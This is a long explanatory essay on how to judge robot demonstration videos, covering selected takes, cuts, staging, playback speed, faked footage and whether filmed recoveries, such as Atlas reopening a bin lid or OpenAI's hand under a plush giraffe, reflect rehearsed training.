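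When the counting starts also matters. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time and its maker restarts the count after each failure, it will eventually succeed twenty times in a row, after about 430 attempts on average. A maker who published only those twenty successes would be selecting a streak, just as others select a take, and the limit of 86% would be wrong.

### Uncut shots

Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, looks for a single continuous shot of the whole task, and says its absence usually suggests that the robot isn't doing the task well. NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* quotes him on a Tesla video in which Optimus appeared to do several everyday jobs. The only unbroken sequence longer than a few seconds showed a slow walk on flat ground, and the others changed viewpoint after two or three seconds. Righetti added that scientific papers always require uncut footage.

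Cuts let a maker choose the best take of each part separately. Suppose a task has five parts, and the robot completes each one 60% of the time. It will complete all five in a row only 8% of the time, so the crew will need about 13 full attempts on average to get one uncut success. If the crew can cut, it can film each part until it works, which takes fewer than two attempts per part on average.

An uncut shot therefore shows that the robot can complete the whole task, and makes a lucky clip harder to produce. It doesn't show how many takes came before. The robot that succeeds 20% of the time is just as likely to get its clip in ten takes if every take is uncut. Righetti's rule works better in research, where a paper normally reports the number of trials with the film.

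An uncut video of someone interfering with a robot is more convincing if the person interferes several times. Calvert describes a 44-second run in April 2024 in which someone spoiled five attempts by Nadia, an earlier IHMC humanoid, to open a door, and the robot got through on the sixth. If a robot had a 60% chance of recovering from each disturbance, it would recover from five in a row only 8% of the time. Ten takes would have about a 55% chance of producing such a clip, but would almost certainly produce one with a single recovery.

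The five recoveries aren't fully independent evidence, though, because Nadia was following a programmed retry rule. Once the rule had worked after one slip, it was likely to work after a similar one.

### Livestreams and live shows

A livestream prevents a company from discarding failures after it has seen them. Figure's package-sorting stream was long enough that luck hardly mattered. If the robots had mishandled one in a hundred of their roughly 60,000 packages, viewers could have seen about 600 failures. But calculating a success rate also requires a count of the failures, which anyone with the recording could make.

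The company still chose the job and the day, and even perfect sorting wouldn't show how the robots respond when someone snatches a package away. A similar stream would be much better evidence of robustness if strangers could interfere whenever they chose.

Failures are harder to hide in a live show than on film because the audience sees the only take. Atlas fell off a stage during a presentation in 2017, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*. But a live show may not include interference. When several Boston Dynamics Spot robots performed a synchronised dance in 2025, the summary in IEEE RAS' video round-up didn't mention anyone getting in their way. An audience also can't always tell who is operating a robot, as Tesla's guests in Burbank found.

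Calvert describes what happened before and during a live demonstration of the robot Alex at IHMC's annual open house on 10 April 2026. Visitors would send coloured balls to Alex through a tube, and the robot was supposed to pick up each ball and identify its colour. It was then meant to send a yellow ball back down a chute, carry a green one through a door to a box on another table, and dance for most other colours.

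Rehearsals were only partly successful. Just before the demonstration, the robot, Alex, fell so badly that its legs came off. The team repaired it but avoided any more walking that day, so it stayed at its table, where it picked up and placed 199 balls.

Visitors watched a robot work through a long series of balls live, which is much stronger evidence than a short clip of one ball. The team had dropped walking from the programme because it had just gone wrong, a sensible precaution with a heavy robot near the public. But this shows that a live show can be selective even when the audience sees every attempt, because the organisers choose the tasks beforehand.

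The dissertation doesn't give the number of missed picks, so 199 isn't a success rate either. In the ball-sorting program that the team had demonstrated six days earlier, Alex checked after each grasp whether its hand was empty, and tried again if it was. If the open-house program did the same, a missed grasp would have added a few seconds without changing the total. A robot that grasped successfully 70% of the time would have needed about 284 attempts to place 199 balls.

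Calvert reports no deliberate interference at the open house, but the demonstration six days earlier included some. People put six balls on the table one after another and took one away just before Alex grasped it. Alex recognised the failed pick within three seconds, and it sorted the other five balls by colour. The whole run took 45 seconds. So although the open house provided many attempts, the two events together include only one with reported interference.

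### Visitors who push the robot themselves

James Vincent, who had got nothing from Boston Dynamics in 2018, later toured several humanoid companies for a Harper's Magazine cover story, "Kicking Robots". In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), he warned that companies show only "the highlights reel" because they are trying to attract investment. He also described trying to knock over Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik.

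Vincent wanted to kick the robot, Apollo, but the staff refused and gave him a broom handle with foam taped to the end. He began cautiously, but after they told him he could push harder, he thrust the pole hard into Apollo's chest. It staggered backwards, swung its arms forward, regained its balance and trotted back to stand in front of him. Vincent said he was awestruck, and that robots had got much better since he began writing about them.

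This is better evidence than a company's own clip of a similar shove. Vincent knew how many times he had pushed the robot and had no reason to hide a fall. He also chose the moment and, within limits, the force. But the company had chosen the robot, the room and the pole, and its staff presumably knew roughly what Apollo could withstand when they told him to push harder. A few shoves also give only a rough estimate of how often the robot stays up. If Vincent pushed it five times and it never fell, the lower limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, would be 55%.

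Results from many such visits would be more useful than the result of any one, provided that reporters were equally likely to write about a visit whether or not the robot fell. They might be more likely to report a fall, since it makes a good story. A company that expected this would be careful about whom it allowed to test the robot with a pole.

Reporters can also question people who have seen the unpublished attempts. For a 2026 article on humanoids, Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their flagship robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst said. Kuindersma said he didn't think the problem was totally solved. The article mentions Atlas's recent encounter with a hockey stick, but the question was not about interference.

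Kuindersma had been similarly cautious with Vincent. In a passage from the Harper's story reproduced by Longreads, he calls the arrival of humanoids in homes a "very high uncertainty prediction", and his colleague Marc Theermann doubts it will happen in the foreseeable future. Neither Kuindersma nor Hurst gave a success rate, so their answers can't replace a count of attempts. But both had good commercial reasons to sound more confident, and they had watched their robots fail at stairs and doors far more often than the public has.

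## What was arranged before and after filming

Even when a robot acted by itself and its maker filmed only one attempt, a clip can mislead if the floor, the room or the person interfering made the disturbance easier to withstand than it looks. Viewers can't allow for arrangements they can't see. These arrangements aren't necessarily dishonest. Engineers use mats and safety lines because falls can be expensive and can hurt someone.

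### The room

| Arrangement | How it helps | Can a viewer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, high-grip floor | Any spot is safe to step on, and a long recovery step doesn't slip | The flatness, but hardly the grip |
| Mats | A fall does less damage, so the team can risk harder shoves | Usually, if the floor is in shot |
| Safety line | It catches a falling robot, and a tight one also holds the robot up | The line often, its tension sometimes |
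| Markers on objects | Software can find the object without recognising it | Yes, if they face the camera |
| External tracking cameras | The robot receives exact positions from outside | Rarely, because they are usually above the frame |
| Familiar lighting | Images look like those the engineers tuned or trained the software on | No |
| Cleared scene | There is nothing to trip over or mistake for the target | Only within the frame |

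Mats, like those Ackerman noticed under Atlas in 2016, help the testers more than the robot, since a soft surface is, if anything, slightly harder to balance on. Their presence suggests only that the team thought a fall was possible.

Safety lines are harder to interpret. In 2012 Travis Deyle cited PETMAN, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics built to test protective clothing, as a robot whose video should mention its tether. A commenter on Hizook replied that PETMAN had two attachments, a power supply and a slack line in case it fell. The power supply meant the robot didn't have to carry a heavy battery or engine, and the slack line gave no support while the robot stayed up.

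Had the line been tight and carried a fifth of the robot's weight, the robot would have toppled as though gravity were a fifth weaker, giving it about 12% more time to get a foot down. A sideways pull would help more. A handler who tugs on a lead for half a second with 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5 kg bag, delivers 25 newton-seconds. That is more than a 35 kg robot can absorb from behind without stepping, so a well-timed tug could cancel a solid shove. Viewers can look for sag, since a line that hangs in a curve isn't carrying much.

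A robot can rely on external cameras instead of its own. Deyle gave the example of small four-rotor helicopters at the University of Pennsylvania that flew in tight formation. A system of 20 infrared cameras, costing between $20,000 and $50,000, tracked them to within millimetres. Such systems can take up to 1,000 readings a second. The formation flying depended on the cameras, but the researchers didn't mention them in that video, though they did in the audio of another.

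A robot with this help would easily find a moved box. A box sliding at 0.5 m/s travels half a millimetre between readings, whereas it could travel up to 40 cm between the 2025 Atlas policy's observations. The tracking may also continue when the robot's own arm blocks its view. A recovery in such a room therefore provides evidence about the robot's movement but hardly any about its perception.

Lighting chosen to improve the picture can unintentionally help the robot too. Ackerman's *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video* recommends bright, diffuse light and warns about windows for the sake of the picture. The same light keeps hard shadows and glare out of the robot's camera images. A learned policy benefits further if its training images came from the same room under the same lamps.

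### The person with the stick

The arrangements also include the person who interferes, usually a colleague of the engineers who has probably seen the robot fall in practice and knows roughly what it can withstand. This person chooses the force, direction and timing of the interference, and when to stop.

The timing of a shove alone can decide whether a robot falls, because a robot is much easier to knock over when it is on one leg than on both feet. If a walking robot could withstand a particular sideways shove during 60% of each stride, a stranger who shoved it at random moments would knock it over 40% of the time. A colleague who had learned its rhythm might never knock it over, even though the shoves would look equally hard on film.

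Stopping early helps in a similar way. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of staying on its feet after a light push, 85% after a medium one, 60% after a hard one and 30% after a very hard one. If the tester works up through all four, the robot has a 15% chance of staying up throughout. If the tester stops after the first two, it has an 81% chance. Viewers of the shorter session would see a robot that stayed up, without knowing that the tester had left out the harder pushes.

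People can make these arrangements without meaning to mislead anyone. Those who have spent a week repairing a robot will be careful with it, and Apptronik's staff were careful when they gave James Vincent a foam-tipped pole instead of letting him kick Apollo. Colleagues don't always go easy on a robot, however. The man in the 2016 Atlas video eventually pushed it onto its face, though he still decided when to stop teasing it with the box.

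### Cuts, resets and playback speed

Editing can remove whatever happened between the interference and the recovery. For example, a video might show a man knocking a box from a robot's hands, then cut to another angle and show the robot picking it up. During the cut, someone may have put the box back within reach, turned its marker towards the robot or restarted a frozen program. Roboticists call this a reset.

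Ackerman, who has watched tens of thousands of robot videos, usually assumes that multiple cuts mean multiple takes. He advises researchers to show one uninterrupted take and put the close-ups after it. *Video making*, a set of University of Michigan slides for a robotics course, suggests that students who want several perspectives use either several cameras or several takes, because "no one will be able to tell!" Viewers can't tell because two takes filmed with one camera can produce the same footage as one take filmed with two.

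Where a cut falls matters more than how many cuts there are. A cut between the shove and the recovery removes the evidence that the robot recovered from that shove, while a cut before the shove removes little. Figure's statement that its dishwasher video involved "no resets" is useful because it addresses such gaps. A reset could have occurred at many points in the four-minute video, in which The Decoder counts 61 consecutive actions.

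Playback speed affects how strong the interference looks. At double speed, the robot's body appears to move twice as fast after a shove, so a viewer who estimates the impulse from the film will mistake 20 newton-seconds for 40. Slow motion makes the shove look weaker, but it can also make a barely controlled stagger look steady.

Viewers can often check the playback speed of an interference clip by timing a falling object. A box that drops one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, or about 14 frames at 30 frames a second. If it lands after seven frames, the film is running at double speed. This checks only the fall, and an editor can still speed up the robot's slow search for the box afterwards.

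### Folding towels at 50 times real speed

A video of a robot folding towels shows how badly people can misjudge playback speed. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley programmed a prototype of Willow Garage's PR2 to take unfamiliar towels from a heap, find two neighbouring corners of each, fold it and stack it. The video ran at 50 times real speed. Ness (2010) wrote in the university's announcement, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, that the video "tells the story best", but didn't mention the speed. The video's YouTube title gave the speed, but Deyle pointed out that viewers easily miss a title when another website embeds the video. The technology news site CNET reported that the robot could fold up to 25 towels a minute.

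The robot took about 20 minutes per towel, according to MIT Technology Review's *From the Labs* (2010), so CNET's figure of 25 towels per minute was about 500 times too high. The playback speed explains only part of the error. At 50 times real speed, a towel that takes 20 to 25 minutes to fold takes 24 to 30 seconds on screen, or about two towels a minute. The writer may also have inverted "25 minutes per towel". Gizmodo's *Watch How Seriously the PR2 Robot Takes Its Laundry-Folding Directive* correctly gave the speed as 50x and called the robot really slow.

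The robot was slow mostly because of the time it spent looking. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel explained that comparing two images took two or three seconds. The robot needed so many viewpoints that finding one corner could take five minutes. It had to find two, which could account for half of the 20 minutes.

The speeded-up film misled people about the robot's pace and also hid how it handled errors. When the robot detected an error, it tried to correct it or dropped the towel and started again. A retry that took a minute would last just over a second on film. With this checking, the robot folded all 50 towels in its test, which supports a success rate above 94%, so the film did not mislead people about its reliability.

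Pace affects robustness because a slow robot is exposed to disturbances for longer. If someone bumps the table at random once an hour on average, a 20-minute fold has a 28% chance of at least one bump. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the Berkeley team eventually cut the time to a minute and a half, which reduces the chance to 2.5%. Someone watching at 50 times real speed would not notice this difference.

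Deyle worried that people who had read CNET's figure would not recognise real progress when it came. *SpeedFolding*, a 2022 paper, describes a robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six in earlier work, and succeeded 93% of the time. A reader who remembered CNET's figure, which amounts to 1,500 an hour, would have thought this large advance was a decline.

### Deyle's labels

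Deyle proposed putting small labels in the bottom right corner of research videos, to cover four things:

- **Localization:** "External Camera Localization" if cameras outside the robot track its position.
- **Control:** "Under Teleoperation", "Scripted Motions" or "Autonomous".
- **Speed:** for example, "50 x Realtime".
- **Tether:** "Tethered", which he was less sure about but thought sensible in some cases.

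He argued that it isn't enough to give this information in the audio, the video's description or the accompanying paper, because many viewers will never hear or read it. He exempted films, art and performances, and accepted that labels can't list every limitation.

Willow Garage's rule about disclosing teleoperation in every frame also required any footage the company published to show the exact speed-up, according to Ken, the former employee who described the rule in the comments. Since the rule was for the company's own footage, it presumably didn't bind the Berkeley researchers, although they were using a Willow Garage robot.

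Other commenters thought that labels would achieve little. Bert said that a phrase like "External Camera Localization" would be understood only by people who didn't need it, and suggested linking to a page in plain English. William agreed about the wording and added that videos are sales tools, so their makers are unlikely to list what a robot can't do. Karl suspected bruised egos, and noted that groundbreaking work had been done without a well-informed public. Bouke Versteegh predicted that people would drop the caveats when they passed the story on.

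Deyle answered that a small label takes almost no effort to add and that most people can ignore it. He is right about the labels for speed and control, which need only a few ordinary words. Bert's objection is a good reason to reword the localization label, perhaps as "cameras in the room guide this robot", but not to leave it out. Versteegh's objection is harder to answer, because a label in the picture can remain when the video is reposted and still not change what people believe.

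Ackerman's later tips, which the IEEE's robotics society publishes, cover all four of Deyle's points and add that a video should disclose when it makes several experiments look like one. Ackerman also wants this disclosure on the video itself. The society's *Video Submission Guidelines* recommend the tips to researchers but don't require a label for speed or autonomy. They do set out file sizes and formats, and warn that the society may reject a video that won't play.

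*Making videos of Stretch*, from Hello Robot, describes adding text about teleoperation, autonomy and speed to videos of the company's mobile robot, Stretch. Hello Robot's chief technology officer in 2023 was Charlie Kemp, the adviser whom Deyle credits with teaching him "robot video ethics". For a video of its earlier EVE robots, 1X ruled out teleoperation, computer graphics, cuts, speed-ups and scripted playback, going further on editing than Deyle asked. Token Runner's check in October 2026 found that many humanoid videos still had no label. Deyle's labels would not cover how slippery the floor was or whether the person pushing had practised.

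### Footage that is not what it seems

In 2019 the visual effects company Corridor Digital released a parody in which people hit a humanoid robot with a hockey stick until it turns a gun on them. An actor in a motion-capture suit played the robot, and animators added the machine afterwards, according to Gizmodo's *That Viral Video of a Robot Uprising Is Fake*. Shortened copies spread without context, and many people thought they were real. One clue that the video is fake is that the tester holds back his blows to avoid hurting the actor. Gizmodo adds that Boston Dynamics had no need to hold back with a real robot, but this is only partly true because a real robot can break.

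The parody was loosely labeled, with the words "Bosstown Dynamics" in the corner. A follow-up that October had the same words and a written disclaimer, but PolitiFact was still explaining in 2022 that it was a joke. This partly supports Versteegh, although "Bosstown Dynamics" was a very poor label because it differs from the real company's name by only one syllable.

Generative AI has made such footage much easier to produce. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, examined videos of armed humanoids modelled on Unitree's G1, which had spread in many languages with the claim that they showed Chinese military exercises. The user who posted them on the Chinese platform Bilibili had marked them as AI-generated, but people who reposted them left the notice out. Steinwehr found a robot passing through a stack of sandbags and another pulling its leg through a solid fence. In an interference clip, viewers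 can look for similar errors where the stick meets the robot. The body should start to move when the stick lands, not before or noticeably after. Realistic contact is only weak evidence that a clip is real, though, because video generators keep improving.

Timing can also reveal that a video of a real robot was staged. In January 2019 a video appeared to show a self-driving Tesla knocking down a Russian robot called Promobot in Las Vegas. The Moscow Times (2019) quoted Wired's observation that the robot seemed to start falling just before the car reached it, and that a rope was trailing away from the scene.

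It is harder to tell what was arranged in a clip from September 2026, which looks like security-camera footage from an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov. A customer offers the shop's humanoid his hand, gets no response and pushes its shoulder. The robot then takes up a fighting stance and kicks toward him while staff try to restrain it. Tangermann (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved*, writes that the robot appears to be a Unitree G1 and that it started playing fight music. About 20 seconds later it stopped abruptly and raised its arms. He leaves open whether somebody was controlling the robot remotely, whether it was following a preset routine and whether the whole scene was scripted.

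*Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* (Tom's Guide) traced the video to what appears to be the shop's own Instagram account, which had posted many comic videos of the robot. The reporter thought the footage was real but probably staged, mainly because a woman behind the desk hardly reacts. He also noticed an employee apparently touching the robot's back between the push and the first kick. In the Russian report *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, Jin (2026) mentions the theory that the shop wanted publicity and says that nobody had commented officially.

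The music, the stock kicks and the sudden end fit a stored routine, which the employee's touch may have started. If so, the push didn't cause the kicks, and the clip shows at most that a G1 kept its balance after a light shove. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the kicks as a response to the push. It cites the robot's humanoid form and behaviour as evidence that it was autonomous, but the Optimus robots in Burbank were also humanoid, and they were teleoperated.

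Makers also publish computer-generated videos. Futurism reported that one video, in which two robotic arms that double as bedside lamps fold blankets, was a render. The robot's designer, Aaron Tan, said a working prototype existed but would not show it yet. Viewers have also mistaken real footage for fake, accusing EngineAI of faking its robot and calling the Saratov footage AI slop. A clip with no known source deserves little weight either way until someone finds out who filmed it.

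### Every experiment is arranged

A mat, a marker or a colleague with a stick is no reason to dismiss a video, since all experiments are arranged. Engineers who crash-test cars choose the wall, the speed and the dummy, and nobody calls the result fake. But they also state those conditions, so someone else can repeat the test with one of them changed.

The towel experiment meets this standard much better than its video does. The researchers published their method and number of trials, and varied the towels' size, material and appearance. A reader who doubted that the robot could handle a striped towel could use these details to decide what to test next.

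The maker of an interference video would have to describe the floor, list any markers, lines and outside cameras, and explain who pushed the robot and how they chose when to push. An outsider could then cover the markers, swap the rubber floor for polished tiles or time each shove at random. If the robot copes equally well after a change, that arrangement contributed little to the original result. If it starts to fall, the original clip depended on something viewers couldn't see. The safety line can stay attached throughout if it is slack, because a slack line takes no weight until the robot is already falling.

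## Whether the interference shown stands for interference not shown

A robot that reopens a bin lid by itself, at the first attempt and in an ordinary room, has shown that it can cope with a closed lid. Even an honest video of this can't show whether the robot could also cope with a lid that someone has taped shut. That depends largely on how the robot learned to reopen lids, which makers sometimes explain in the text they publish with a video.

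### The closed lid and the sliding bin

The electric Atlas video that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute released on 20 August 2025 comes with an unusually clear explanation. In the uncut video, Atlas tidies up parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. It takes Spot's legs from a cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf. It then takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts the plates in it. Once the cart is empty, Atlas turns to a blue bin on the floor behind it and moves the remaining parts by the handful into a wheeled truck.

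While Atlas works, an employee with a hockey stick shuts the lid of a bin and then drags the bin away. The Association for Advancing Automation wrote that Atlas was filling this bin, but the makers' description suggests that it was the blue bin, which Atlas opens and empties. The robot adjusts and carries on, and it looks as though it is improvising.

Boston Dynamics explains that the first versions of the policy had no useful response when a part fell on the ground or the bin lid closed. The team then demonstrated examples of the robot recovering "from such disturbances" and retrained the network. The new policy could react, and the team did not have to change the algorithm.

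### Learning to recover from demonstrations

The early failures follow from the policy's reliance on human demonstrations. If every demonstration goes smoothly, the network is never trained on images of a lid that has closed halfway through the job. When the lid does close, the network still has to output some movement, and it may well lower the hand as usual and hit the lid.

To fill the gap, someone has to create the problem and solve it by controlling the robot. An operator in a VR headset controls Atlas and, when the lid closes, makes the robot reopen it. The operator sees the scene through the cameras in the robot's head, so the recorded solution depends only on visual information that the policy will also receive. After training on enough of these recordings, the network associates an image of a closed lid with the movements for opening it.

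The clip therefore shows a response that the team had taught. The network had to adapt that response rather than replay it, because the lid won't have closed at exactly the same moment in the demonstrations, with the robot's hands in exactly the same place. But it didn't have to discover on its own that a closed lid can be opened.

Boston Dynamics does not say how many recoveries its operators demonstrated or how often the retrained policy succeeded. It gives a fallen part and a closing lid as examples of the problems they recovered from, but it doesn't say whether a sliding bin was another, and viewers can't tell from the film. If nobody had demonstrated a recovery from a sliding bin, Atlas's response to the second use of the hockey stick is considerably more impressive than its response to the first.

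The company argues that its policies learn more than the particular cases they practise. It says evidence is accumulating that policies trained on many different tasks "generalize and recover better" than those trained on one or a few, a passage The Robot Report also quotes. This is plausible, because a network that has opened many kinds of container has more to draw on when a lid closes. But the claim only compares two ways of training, and a policy can recover better than one trained on one or a few tasks and still recover badly from something new.

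### Random pushes in simulation

Engineers use a similar method to teach robots balance. A person can't easily demonstrate how a humanoid should catch itself after a kick, but a simulator can shove a virtual robot millions of times without breaking anything. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a scoring rule rewards those that work. Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics uses reinforcement learning for Atlas as well.

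In a typical set-up, the simulator changes the robot's velocity every few seconds by a random amount in a random direction. The controller gains points for following its commands and loses them when the robot falls, so it gradually learns where to step after each kind of push, without anyone specifying the right response.

This covers the chosen range of pushes thoroughly. At one push every five seconds, ten simulated years contain about 63 million pushes. If only one in a thousand is near the maximum strength and catches the robot on one leg on a slippery floor, the controller is still trained on that combination about 63,000 times, more than any team could stage by pushing a physical robot.

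Training on a range of pushes guarantees nothing about pushes outside that range. Suppose the largest push in training changes the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s, and someone then kicks the real robot twice as hard. The controller may still keep the robot upright, since the physics of a fall changes smoothly and the robot usually needs only a slightly longer step to recover from a slightly harder push. It will fail at some strength, which can only be found by testing.

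Pushes can also differ in more than strength. A person who leans on the robot applies a small force for several seconds, and the robot has to lean against that force, then adjust again when the person steps away. A controller trained only on sudden changes of speed may do this poorly. It may also not cope with a tug on one wrist, or a shove while the robot is carrying a heavy box, unless its simulated training included them.

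Engineers could sample a wider range of pushes in training, but if the pushes are too hard at the start, the simulated robot falls every time and learns nothing. A controller trained to withstand very hard pushes may also walk with a wide, cautious gait that wastes energy under ordinary conditions.

### OpenAI's robot hand and the plush giraffe

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI filmed a robot hand turning a Rubik's cube while someone prodded it with a plush giraffe. The film is a useful comparison with the Atlas video because OpenAI reported that it had never trained the hand on the disturbances in the film.

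The hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) learned entirely in simulation. To avoid pushes that were too hard at the start, OpenAI used a method it called automatic domain randomization. Training begins with a single simulated world. The program then repeatedly picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the edge of its current range. After 240 results at that edge, it averages the number of successful moves. The program widens the range if the average is at least 20 and narrows it if the average is 10 or less. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams, and the cube policy had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

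The wide ranges helped the hand cope with the physical world, which it had never encountered. A simpler test required it to turn a plain block to a series of target positions. On the real robot, a policy trained on manually set ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row. A policy trained for the same time on automatically widening ranges averaged 13.3, and a version with much more training averaged 32. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. Varied training can therefore prepare a robot for some conditions that nobody simulated exactly.

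Besides using the giraffe, the researchers in the film poked the cube with a pen, put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and covered the scene with a blanket. The paper says that they did not quantify how well the hand did in these tests, but that it could still perform "multiple face rotations and cube flips" in all of them.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the hand could perform most flips and rotations under every disturbance, though not at its best. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* then went further, reporting that the hand had solved the cube while someone prodded it with the giraffe. The hand could make several correct moves without coming close to solving the cube.

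Even without interference, the hand usually failed to finish. The researchers ran ten trials with a scramble that needed 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 successful moves. The best policy completed the sequence twice, and a third trial ended one move short. It got at least halfway in six trials. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never completed the sequence.

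If every move is equally hard, two successes in ten attempts correspond to a success rate of about 96% per move. Suppose prodding reduced this to 90%. The hand would still make ten correct moves in a row in 35% of attempts, so a good short clip would be easy to film, but it would complete all 43 moves only about 1% of the time. A film of a few moves under disturbance could therefore show a robot that almost never finishes its task when disturbed.

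### How new the giraffe was

OpenAI had simulated some of the giraffe's effects on the cube, though certainly not the giraffe itself. During training, a randomly generated network applied forces and twists to every piece of the cube and interfered with the commands to the hand's motors. The researchers included this interference to stand for physical effects that their simulator left out. Most of the filmed disturbances resemble some form of interference used in training.

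| Disturbance on film | Closest thing in training | What was still new |
|---|---|---|
| Pen or plush giraffe | Random forces on each piece of the cube | A solid object getting in the way |
| Rubber glove | Random friction and finger sizes | The way rubber stretches and sticks |
| Tied fingers | Random joint limits and altered motor commands | Fingers that can move only together |
| Blanket | Random lighting, colours and camera positions | A cover hiding the hand and cube |

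The blanket is the furthest from anything in training, because none of the random changes listed for the vision system covers the scene. The cameras supplied the cube's position and orientation in these tests, but the hand probably still had some help from the sensors inside the cube, which could presumably keep transmitting its face angles through the blanket.

None of this makes OpenAI's statement false, because the hand had not practised with those objects. Keeping them out of training was also a better test of generality than most interference videos provide. But although "never trained with them" is true of the giraffe, it is only partly true of being poked.

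### Gary Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accused OpenAI of overstating its result. According to Design News, he objected mainly that the hand followed an existing algorithm instead of figuring out how to solve the cube. He also criticized the 20% success rate on the hardest scrambles and complained on Twitter that OpenAI had not changed a blog post he considered misleading. *Cube Controversy* notes that OpenAI's report had focused mostly on dexterity.

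OpenAI's announcement answers part of this by naming Kociemba's algorithm as the source of the solution steps and giving the 20% rate near the top. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* also points out that both the paper and the announcement presented the project as one about manipulating the cube. Marcus still had a point about the headline, since many people who read that a robot has solved a Rubik's cube will assume it worked out the moves.

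The argument about the algorithm has little bearing on robustness, because a hand can be robust however the next move is chosen. The success rate matters more. The most serious gap in the evidence for robustness, which OpenAI acknowledged in the paper, was the lack of any count of successes and failures with the giraffe, the glove or the blanket. OpenAI did count them for other disturbances, such as disabling a joint, but only in simulation.

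### Rehearsed, familiar and new disturbances

Disturbances fall into three groups, based on how they relate to a robot's training. Some are rehearsed, meaning the robot practised them or its engineers tuned it on them. Others are new examples of a familiar kind, like a lid that closes faster than in any demonstration. The rest are of a new kind and require a response unlike any in training.

A hypothetical humanoid moves boxes from a table to a shelf. Its engineers have demonstrated recoveries with brown cardboard boxes. In some demonstrations a colleague slid the box up to 50 cm along the table, and in others knocked it out of the robot's hands onto the floor. The balance controller was trained on pushes of up to 0.5 m/s with the robot's hands empty.

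| What happens | Relation to training | What a recovery would show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone slides the box 30 cm to the left, as in the demonstrations | Rehearsed | The training worked |
| Someone slides it 40 cm in a direction that nobody demonstrated | New example of a familiar kind | The policy can fill the gaps between demonstrations |
| Someone knocks a white box out of its hands | New example of a familiar kind | The response doesn't depend on the colour brown |
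| Someone shoves the robot while its hands are empty, at 0.6 m/s | New example, just outside the range | Balance extends a little beyond the practised pushes |
| Someone puts the box behind a chair | New kind | The robot can search for something it can't see |
| Someone places an identical box beside the first | New kind | The robot can keep track of which box it was moving |
| The bottom of the box gives way and tins roll across the floor | New kind | The robot can change its plan when carrying the box no longer achieves anything |

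The boundaries between situations are blurred, partly because people and networks group them differently. A person regards a lid closed by hand and a lid closed with a hockey stick as the same problem. But the camera images show an arm across the bin in one case and a long pole in the other, and a policy trained only on the first may behave strangely when it encounters the second. Conversely, a person might consider a box on a trolley quite different from a box on a table, while the network handles both the same way because the box fills the same part of the image.

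It is therefore better to describe a disturbance by measurable quantities, such as how far the box moved, how much it weighed and when it moved. The engineers can then state the range covered in training, and anyone can check whether a filmed disturbance falls inside it. Without that information, someone watching the box robot couldn't tell the first row of the table from the second.

### Where rehearsal is enough

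Training a robot on the disturbances it is likely to meet is sound engineering. Pilots likewise practise engine failures in simulators so that they don't have to rely on improvising. If lids in a factory often fall shut, the factory needs a robot that opens them again, however the robot learned to do so.

In some workplaces, disturbances vary so little that a robot can handle most of them with rehearsed recoveries. A warehouse robot might face 1,000 disturbances, of which 950 are rehearsed, 40 are new examples of familiar kinds and 10 are of new kinds. If it recovers from 98% of the rehearsed ones, 90% of the new examples and 20% of the new kinds, it fails 31 times, 19 of them on rehearsed disturbances. Its makers would prevent more failures by perfecting its rehearsed recoveries than by preparing it for new disturbances.

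In a family home, the same robot might face 1,000 disturbances, of which 500 are rehearsed, 300 are new examples of rehearsed kinds, and 200 are of new kinds. It would fail 200 times, and 160 of those failures would come from the new kinds. Its recovery rate would drop from about 97% to 80%, although the robot hasn't changed. A video of it reopening a lid would look equally good in either setting.

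Engineers can also add to the list of rehearsed disturbances. When a robot fails in a new way, an operator can demonstrate the recovery and the engineers can retrain the policy, as they did with Atlas. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who devised tasks meant to defeat current methods, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots without touch sensing could learn. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but more demonstrations seemed to be enough.

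This approach can address a new kind of failure only after it happens or someone thinks of it. That is acceptable if the first failure means a dropped box, but much less so if it means a heavy robot falling down a staircase. The approach also works best if new kinds of failure become rarer over time. They probably do in a warehouse with standard boxes, but less so in a home, which acquires new furniture, pets and visitors.

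### What the rehearsed recovery leaves open

A clip like the Atlas video is weak evidence of wider ability, as a comparison of two imaginary policies shows. One has learned only the recoveries it practised, and the other can handle a wide variety of problems with containers. Both practised reopening a closed lid and succeed 95% of the time, so seeing it done doesn't help a viewer tell which policy is at work. Neither has practised opening a lid that someone has taped shut. If the broader policy manages this half the time and the narrower one 5% of the time, a single success favours the broader policy by ten to one.

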